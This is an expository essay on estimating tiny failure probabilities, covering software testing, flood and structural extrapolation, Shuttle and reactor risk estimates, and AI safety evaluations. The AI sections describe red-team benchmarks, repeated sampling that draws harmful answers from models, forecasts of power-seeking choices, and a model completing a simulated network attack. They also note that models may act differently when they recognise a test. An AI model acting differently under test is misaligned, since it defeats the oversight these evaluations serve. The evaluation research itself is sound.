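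Such a belief might rest on the record of the development method. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all n of its previous uses, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will produce another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will not be ultra-reliable. Mathematical proofs about the software can also help, but a proof may contain an error, and the formal description it applies to may not match the product in use. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining prior confidence with test results would support somewhat stronger claims, though still far from the levels that regulators wanted.

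### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually repair the faults they find, so a system should improve during testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a military-style command and control system. A statistical model estimated the mean time to the next failure as debugging went on.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
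|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

Each extra unit of mean time to failure took about 43 units of testing between the 40th and 50th failures, and about 113 between the 120th and 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and the only direct evidence that a repair has not done so is another long run without failure.

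At about the same time, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Even then, one failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

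They also checked whether extrapolating from debugging would help. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Designers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and then use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose shared mistakes make them fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that testers could run the system for 100 years and probably see no joint failure, so they would have no reason to doubt that the versions were independent. To rule out such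 failures by testing, they would need as many hours as for a single program with the same target failure rate.

Butler and Finelli's results are less discouraging for systems that seldom have to act. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs about 16 months of testing. The reactor utility could consider a statistical test because emergencies are rare and a simulator can produce thousands of them.

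### One in a billion across a fleet

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure implies around 100 million flying hours in total, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the limit is reasonable, even though nobody could show before an aircraft entered service that its software met it.

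Aviation regulators accepted this. The industry's software standard prescribes how developers should write and check the code, rather than setting a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice provides far less assurance than is needed. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reply that the approach has worked. They report that in nearly 30 years no passenger jet has been lost because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements, and that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021.

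If the fleet averaged half its 2021 size over 30 years, and every aircraft carried such software and flew nine hours a day, it flew roughly 1.3 billion hours. With no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a little over two per billion hours. This record is impressive, but the industry obtained it with passengers on board. It is also an average over many designs, so a new design may be worse. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Daniels and Tudor leave out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 because the software met its requirements and the requirements were at fault.

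### What the bounds assume

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and found that it still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of no more than one in a billion, compared with one in ten million for an earlier plant. Fast, cheap computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment was sound and whether testers could recognise a wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini said they would now put more emphasis on how confident an engineer can be in a claim. They also said that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, although their earlier paper had often been misread as setting a universal limit of one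 in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

Bounds from failure-free testing depend on these assumptions:

- The tests come from the same mix of situations as real use, and the chance of failure stays constant from one test to the next.
- Someone, or some program, recognises every failure.
- Nobody changes the system during or after the test.

Daniels and Tudor think that software often violates the first assumption. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. It will run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail on the next leap day, when Littlewood and Strigini's formula would have given a chance of failure of less than one in 1,000. Running a million copies for an hour each also does not show that one copy can run for a day, because some faults appear only after data has built up in memory. Reusing software in a new setting can also invalidate an old record,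 as happened when the Ariane 5 rocket used software from Ariane 4.

Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistical models of software failure are generally flawed and that developers should rely more on formal proofs. Their examples are convincing, but they do not weaken the case against claiming very small failure probabilities, because in each example the violated assumption makes the system look safer than it is. The required number of tests is therefore best treated as a minimum.

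### A harmful answer in a billion

AI developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers in a set of tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule of three to such results. AdvBench, a widely used set of prompts that ask for harmful content, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score. The largest test set in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it gives a bound of about one in 700.

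A developer would need about three billion harmless answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful ones is at most one in a billion, or 4.6 billion for 99% confidence. Even such a low rate matters because so many people use these models. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users. One harmful answer in a billion would then mean two or three a day, or about 900 a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If they send as many messages each as users did in 2025, the total would be about 1,500 harmful answers a year. It may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the service more often over time. Even a few harmful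 answers a day would be serious if they were working instructions for a biological weapon rather than rude replies.

A large developer could run three billion test queries. At the 2025 rate of about 29,000 messages a second, ChatGPT handled that many in 29 hours. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most a benchmark can feasibly contain, which would support a bound of only about one in 33,000, but a large developer could generate and run far more automatically. It is harder to establish whether the assumptions behind the test hold, a problem Littlewood and Strigini identified in 2011.

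No team of people could read three billion answers, so another program would have to judge them. If that program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, people would have 30,000 false alarms to check. If it missed half of the harmful answers, the bound would double to two in a billion. If it could not recognise one kind of harm at all, the test would give no bound for that kind.

The queries must also be independent and resemble real use. Test designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and these provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones, given groups of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation within each group. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more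 than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Testing a model once on each query can miss harmful answers, because the model can answer the same query differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 313 harmful queries once each, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. When it answered each query 10,000 times, 74% of the queries produced at least one. Attackers can keep asking and can share any wording that works, so the mix of queries after release may shift towards those on which the model fails. Developers also keep updating their models, and a clean record for one version may not hold for the next.

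Testers can learn more from each test by looking for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. Kaur considers a team of attackers who would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail against a new model, that is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses would be that the harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them on other models. The result would indicate whether the model is dangerous or acceptable, but would not give a rate of harm in use.

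A developer could instead test only the dangerous requests. Suppose that one query in a million asks for help with a weapon and that all other queries are harmless. A representative sample of three billion queries would contain about 3,000 weapon requests. If the model refused them all, its failure rate on such requests would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The developer could get the same result by writing and testing just 3,000 realistic weapon requests, and could then multiply one in 1,000 by one in a million to bound the overall failure rate at one in a billion. This takes a millionth of the testing, but the one-in-a-million share of weapon requests is an assumption that the test did not check.

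## How models reach tiny numbers by extrapolating and multiplying

When a failure is too rare to show up in tests, analysts calculate its probability, usually in one of two ways. They may fit a curve to observed events and use it to estimate the chance of something more extreme than anything in the data. Or they may break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Both methods are often necessary, but they tend to turn modest errors in the inputs into large relative errors in the result, especially when the result is very small.

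### Extrapolating into the tail

Suppose that a river's highest level each year follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of five metres and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 50 centimetres. An eight-metre flood wall is then six standard deviations above the average, and the chance of a flood in any one year is about one in a billion. An engineer with a century of records has seen nothing like such a flood, so the figure comes entirely from the formula for the curve's *tail*, the part that holds rare, extreme outcomes.

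The engineer may have the spread slightly wrong, or the curve may have the wrong shape. The third column of the table below assumes a true standard deviation of 55 centimetres, 10% more than the engineer's figure. The last column keeps the engineer's 50 centimetres but replaces the normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has a heavier tail.

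| Wall height | Engineer's estimate of a flood in one year | Relative error if the spread is 10% larger | Relative error if the tail is heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00 m | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 6.55 m | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7.38 m | 1 in a million | 8 | 170 |
| 8.00 m | 1 in a billion | 25 | 27,000 |

The error in the standard deviation matters more for higher walls because the chance of exceeding z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). For the eight-metre wall, z is 6 and the exponent is −18. If the standard deviation is really 55 centimetres, z is 5.45 and the exponent is about −15, which makes a flood some 25 times more likely. For the six-metre wall, the exponent changes only from −2 to about −1.7. Each thousandfold reduction in the estimate roughly triples the factor by which it is too low. The margin therefore has to grow as the estimate shrinks, but more slowly, so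 a wall with a lower estimate is still safer.

An error in the shape of the curve is much worse. The two curves give nearly the same chance of a level above six metres, and under either one a century of records would probably contain no level above 6.55 metres, so the records give the engineer little reason to prefer one curve. But if the curve with the heavier tail is right, raising the wall from 7.38 to 8 metres makes a flood only about six times less likely, while the engineer would calculate that it makes a flood a thousand times less likely.

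A margin on the wall's height behaves differently from a margin on the probability. If the engineer has underestimated the spread by this much, increasing the wall's height above the average level by 10% restores the intended probability, whatever it is. This adds 10 centimetres to the six-metre wall and 30 to the eight-metre one. But if the tail is heavier, the wall would have to be about 14 metres high to reduce the chance of a flood to one in a billion.

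*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) reviews how structural engineers make calculations of this kind for buildings and bridges. They assign probability distributions to the loads, materials and dimensions, then calculate the chance that these combine to make the structure fail. They often express the result as a *reliability index*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the structure's expected state and failure. The European building code's standard target is an index of 3.8 over a 50-year life, or a failure probability of about one in 14,000. The target falls to 3.3 where failure would do less harm and rises to 4.3 where it would do more. In the simplest case, where everything follows a normal distribution, if engineers underestimated all the uncertainties by the same amount as in the river example, failure would be 2.8 times as likely as calculated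 at the lowest target, 3.8 times at the standard one and 5.4 times at the highest. The calculated probabilities are therefore most sensitive to this error for the structures whose failure would do the most harm.

Vrouwenvelder treats these probabilities as degrees of belief that help people make decisions, not as actual failure rates, because engineers rarely have enough data to estimate those. Engineers sometimes call such a probability "nominal", meaning that it is useful for comparing two designs calculated in the same way but does not predict how often structures will collapse. The calculation leaves out most human error, which engineers handle separately through quality assurance, and it cannot include hazards that nobody thought of. Vrouwenvelder considers truly unforeseeable hazards very rare and worries more about those that engineers forgot, neglected or underestimated. The standard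 approximation can also settle on the wrong combination of loads and weaknesses, or lose accuracy, without anyone noticing.

### Forecasting rare answers from small tests

AI developers extrapolate when they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to millions of people. The simplest projection multiplies the failure rate in tests by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this and recalculates the result under several definitions of "failure", some of which count gibberish or any answer that is not a refusal. How the models compare depends on the definition. Multiplying by the number of queries does not itself increase the relative error, since an estimated failure rate that is half the true one gives half the true number of failures. But this projection is little help when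 the tests produce no failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in tests. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour each time someone sends it. A query that the model refuses in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with even higher ones.

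They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries above a high score s falls exponentially:

ln(share of queries above s) = as + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The riskiest of n queries in deployment should score roughly at the level that only one query in n exceeds. For comparison, they also fit a normal distribution to all the scores, much as the engineer did with the river.

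The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and a model wrote 100,000 queries for each. In most cases, the researchers used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, or a key word in it, because calculating this takes little compute. They drew sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and made forecasts for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast how often these would lead it to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The table converts the average forecast errors from orders of magnitude into factors.

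| Forecast | Typical error, fit to the ten highest scores | Typical error, normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 50 | 230 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a set probability | 11 | 13,000 |

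The normal fit did badly because it relied on typical queries, which reveal little about the riskiest ones. Its average error for the share of risky misuse queries rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. Part of the reason may be that the researchers forecast only behaviours too rare to expect in the test, so a larger test left rarer behaviours to forecast. The normal fit also underestimated the highest misuse probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the highest scores, and underestimates are the more dangerous error.

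The better method came within a factor of ten of the highest misuse probability in 72% of cases, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so its other forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The formula helps explain why the errors were much smaller for misaligned choices, which the model made with fairly high probability. If the true elicitation probability is 50% and the forecast score is 0.5 too high, the forecast probability is 66%, which is 1.3 times the true value. If the true probability is one in a million, the same error in the score gives a forecast of about one in 4,400, which is 230 times the true value.

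The longest forecasts in these experiments covered somewhat less than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 requires more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale because the longer forecast only extends the same line. But nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out, and the river example shows how much the estimate depends on this. The researchers also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their measured errors do not reflect changes in what people ask or attempts by attackers to adapt.

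### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing methods from statistical physics, where researchers have long had to estimate the probabilities of very rare events. Several groups have now tried such methods on language models, and some have compared the results with known answers.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports an early comparison of methods for estimating small probabilities. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, each of which scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and chooses the one with the highest score. They measured how often each model chose particular tokens on random inputs of a given type, such as fragments of code or Spanish words, by running it on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type.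 They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

The simplest method also extrapolated from a normal distribution. It fitted the distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then calculated the chance that the gap would close. Even after Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to tune the formula, it did barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

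Another method split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than the normal extrapolation but worse than *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more common. To correct for this, importance sampling gives each success less weight, according to how much rarer its input is in the original distribution.

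Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, which is not always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate that hash's probability by treating all hashes as equally likely. An assumption about structure can therefore give an accurate estimate of a tiny probability without any observed examples, if the assumption is right.

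Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and tokens again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The two parts of the model's activity were uncorrelated but could still be related in ways correlation does not measure, such as both tending to be extreme on the same inputs.

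Even the true probabilities were uncertain. With 4.3 billion inputs, a token with a probability of one in 100,000 turns up about 43,000 times, which gives a standard error of about 0.5%. A token with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times, which gives a standard error of 48%. A probability 10,000 times smaller thus has a relative error about 100 times larger, even without extrapolation.

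Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It first estimates how often the model's activity comes moderately close to choosing the target token. Among those cases, it estimates how often the activity comes closer still, and so on until the model chooses the token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the estimated probability of the rare event. The steps need not be independent, because the method measures each probability only among cases that passed the previous step.

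In ideal conditions, the relative error of multilevel splitting grows very slowly as the probability shrinks. Suppose each step has a probability of one in ten and the analyst estimates it from 1,000 independent samples. The relative standard error is then about 23% for a probability of one in a million, which takes six steps, and about 28% for one in a billion, which takes nine. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples to estimate a probability of one in a billion that accurately.

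In practice, Parulekar and Liu's errors were much larger. Their method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activity, and this distribution does not always match the real one in the tail. They chose a Student's t-distribution because normal distributions typically gave errors about five times as large on their measure. Across the methods they tested, the standard deviation of errors for different tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of four to more than 1,000. Their method was usually less biased than recombination, but recombination did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. All these results come from models with at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu don't claim that the results hold for modern models.

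Other researchers work with larger models and complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling with a version of the model whose internal activity the researchers have pushed towards harmful answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a weakness in this approach. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of one in ten million and one in a billion, and the altered model almost always fails in the second way. Most runs then give an estimate near one in a billion, about 100 times too low, while an occasional run includes a failure of the first kind, weights it very heavily and gives an estimate that is far too high. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead and keep shifting effort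 towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

### When safeguards fail together

Engineers often protect against a catastrophe with several safeguards, so that it happens only if all of them fail. If each of three safeguards fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. Engineers can calculate this figure without observing a one-in-a-million event, because a few thousand tests of each safeguard are enough to estimate its failure rate.

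Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. A flood may disable both a pump and its backup in the same basement, or a technician may make the same mistake while servicing both. Suppose that three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. They then fail together about one time in 2,000, which is about 500 times as often as the one in a million that multiplication gives.

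| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the common cause | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 |

From the third safeguard on, each addition lowers the estimate but hardly changes the true probability, so the relative error grows as fast as the estimate shrinks. This is a floor, as defined earlier. A fifth safeguard of the same kind would add almost no protection, whereas halving the share of failures with a common cause would almost halve the risk. Some regulators therefore limit the reliability that designers may claim for redundant systems.

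Multiplication can also enlarge errors when the safeguards really are independent. If an analyst estimates each failure rate at half its true value, the product is eight times too low with three safeguards and 16 times too low with four. The errors may partly cancel if some rates are too high and others too low, but errors that share a source, such as tests that were too easy, will not.

Software failures can coincide without any obvious common cause. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They ran all the versions on a million test inputs and found that different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

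One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no trouble and the other 1% make any version fail a tenth of the time. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs and three once in a billion. But on a hard input, two versions fail together one time in 100 and three one time in 1,000. Over all inputs, two therefore fail together once in 10,000 and three once in 100,000, which is 100 and 10,000 times as often as independence implies. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from one another or make the same mistake. As Butler and Finelli pointed out, ordinary testing would seldom reveal such joint failures, because they are still rare.

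### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Analysts of AI misuse multiply in a similar way, but they multiply an attacker's chances of success at each stage instead of the failure rates of safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyberattacks as part of a proposal for common thresholds across AI companies. They estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm from each success. To show how a success probability can come from separate stages, they give these figures for an attack that takes control of a company's network:

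| Stage | Chance of success, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% |
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Moving through the network | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
| Causing damage or making money | 80% |

The product is 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a direct test in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts (60%), about seven times the product. The researchers don't explain the difference, and they use the 60% figure in their estimates of harm. If they used 8.4% instead, their estimate of the extra harm that attacks of this type cause each year would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

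The gap could have several causes. The stage figures come from an earlier study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which have different bottlenecks. The simulation also gave every model the same way in. Without the 60% chance of getting in, the product rises to 14%, still less than a quarter of the test result. The test also had only ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its six successes runs from about 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation of the same model found only three successes in ten, and the interval for that result would include the product.

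Correlation between stages could also contribute, though Anterola and colleagues do not cite it as a cause. They note that multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance of success among attackers who have completed all the earlier stages, but acknowledge that their cyber model neglects correlation across stages and does not adjust the stage figures for attackers' skill. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each of seven stages, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate at a single stage is 60%, and raising that to the seventh power gives 2.8%. But the skilled half complete all seven stages 48% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true overall success rate is 24%, more than eight times as high. Attackers who reach the later stages are mostly skilled, so an average over all attackers understates their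 chances.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues define the stage probabilities separately for attackers of different skill, so in principle their figures already include this effect. They also warn against treating every stage as a single obstacle. For example, an attacker may have several ways of obtaining a pathogen and needs only one to work. If three independent ways each have a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting past this stage is 27%, so an analyst who considers only one of them will underestimate the overall probability.

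AI may act as a common cause by helping an attacker with several stages at once. If it made success 20% more likely at each of six stages, the whole attack would become about three times as likely. Anterola and colleagues expect the physical and practical stages of a biological attack to limit this effect for now, but they think laboratory automation and better design tools are already weakening those barriers. Unlike the cyber model, the biological model has no direct test that could reveal a sevenfold gap. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the stage probabilities have to come from expert judgement, and whether those judgements capture the dependence between stages remains disputed.

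Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence of this kind, and recommend statistical tools that can represent it. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events in which the probability of each one depends on the events that lead to it, so an attacker's skill can affect every stage. A *copula* is a formula that links separate probability distributions and specifies how strongly they move together. With either tool, the analyst still has to decide how strong the dependence is. In the example with three safeguards, assuming that 1% of failures had a common cause when the true figure was 5% would underestimate the risk almost fivefold.

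## How past estimates of small risks turned out

Nobody can check a single estimate of one in a billion against experience, because the event will probably not happen even if the true probability is one in a thousand. Researchers therefore compare less extreme estimates with long records, such as rocket launches or years of reactor operation, or pool thousands of estimates and count how often supposedly rare misses occur. Both kinds of evidence include very large errors at small probabilities, but also some small probabilities that people estimated well and some that they put too high.

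### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official inquiry's report, Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

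By 2005 NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, according to a newspaper count quoted in *the numerology of risk in space flight*, and it lost none in the remaining 22. The final rate was about one in 68, which is 1.5 times the engineers' figure and almost 1,500 times the managers'. With only two losses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 560 to one in 19, but even its lower end is nearly 180 times the managers' estimate. The engineers may also have been optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated that the risk had fallen from about one in nine on the first flights to about one in 90 on the last.

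NASA had better evidence. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below one in 100 but probably not to one in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, describes one in 100,000 as the risk that managers aimed for. If so, the managers' mistake was to use a target as an estimate, and we can learn little from the case about errors in calculation.

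Managers also treated earlier flights as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, on one flight by a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

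NASA management put the risk from the Space Shuttle's main engines at one in 100,000 per flight, their manufacturer at one in 10,000, engineers at a NASA centre at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. No main engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. Even if the risk of such a loss had been one in 100 per flight, there would have been a 26% chance of that outcome, so the record does little to settle which estimate was best.

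### Reactor core damage

Nuclear power is a fairer test, because analysts calculated the risk in detail by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, examined two plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years. The observed rate of core melts depends on which accidents and reactors people count.

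| What to count | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4 |
| Melted reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima | 4 | 1 in 3,600 | 5.5 |
| Melted reactors in all three accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 7 |
| All reactors with serious fuel damage, including early and experimental ones | 12 | 1 in 1,200 | 17 |

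In 2011, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, counted twelve damaged reactors. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) counted four. From that count they calculated a risk, rounded to one in 5,000 per reactor per year, and said it was 200 times the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 estimate. But that estimate was for a meltdown at an American plant in which radioactive material also escapes the containment building, and one of the four reactors, Chernobyl, had no such building.

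People who think the estimates were sound would leave out Chernobyl, because its Soviet design differed greatly from the plants in the 1975 study, and the early reactors, because many were experimental. They would also count Fukushima once, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors there. Critics reply that Fukushima is the kind of common-cause failure that a good estimate should include, and that someone living near a reactor cares about the reactors people actually build. Both sides have a point, because the defenders are asking whether the analysts were right about the plants they studied, while the critics are asking whether the world should have relied on their number.

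If the true rate had been one in 20,000 per reactor-year everywhere, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would have been about 4%. For the United States alone, which had one meltdown in some 3,600 reactor-years, the chance is about one in six, so the US record is only weak evidence against that rate. Stopping the count in 2011, just after an accident, also makes the rate look high. By 2025 the total was about 20,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, which lowers the rates in the table by more than a quarter.

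Figures quoted in public were often vaguer than the calculations behind them. Two months before Chernobyl, the Ukrainian power minister put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years," as quoted in Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. It is unclear whether the figure applied to one reactor or to all of Ukraine's.

The 1975 estimate was only five times larger than the Shuttle managers' figure, but it was off by a factor of perhaps four to 17, while theirs was off by a factor of 1,500. The size of an estimate is evidently a poor guide to its error unless we also know how people made it.

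### Extreme confidence in the laboratory

Psychologists can ask for thousands of estimates and check them all. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to choose between two answers to a question, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and to state the odds that they had chosen correctly. The researchers first explained what large odds mean. Participants were wrong 12–19% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000 to one, and 4–10% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one.

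The participants were right more often when they gave higher odds. But their stated chance of error fell a thousandfold, while their actual error rate fell by a factor of roughly two or three. The actual rate was 120 to 190 times the stated chance at the lower odds, and 40,000 to 100,000 times at the higher odds. Many participants were willing to bet money on their odds.

How far this carries over to risk analysis is debatable. People rarely need to tell odds of a thousand to one from odds of a million to one, and some participants may have used the larger number to mean "certain". The choice of questions also matters. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) argued that quiz writers favour surprising facts. When the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which was larger, overconfidence disappeared on average.

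People are also overconfident when they give ranges instead of odds. CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, summarises experiments in which people gave ranges meant to miss the true value only 2% of the time. The ranges missed it between 5% and 50% of the time.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists have published error bars with their measurements for more than a century, and later measurements show how accurate they were. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take four. The modern value is about 16 kilometres per second higher, four times the stated error.

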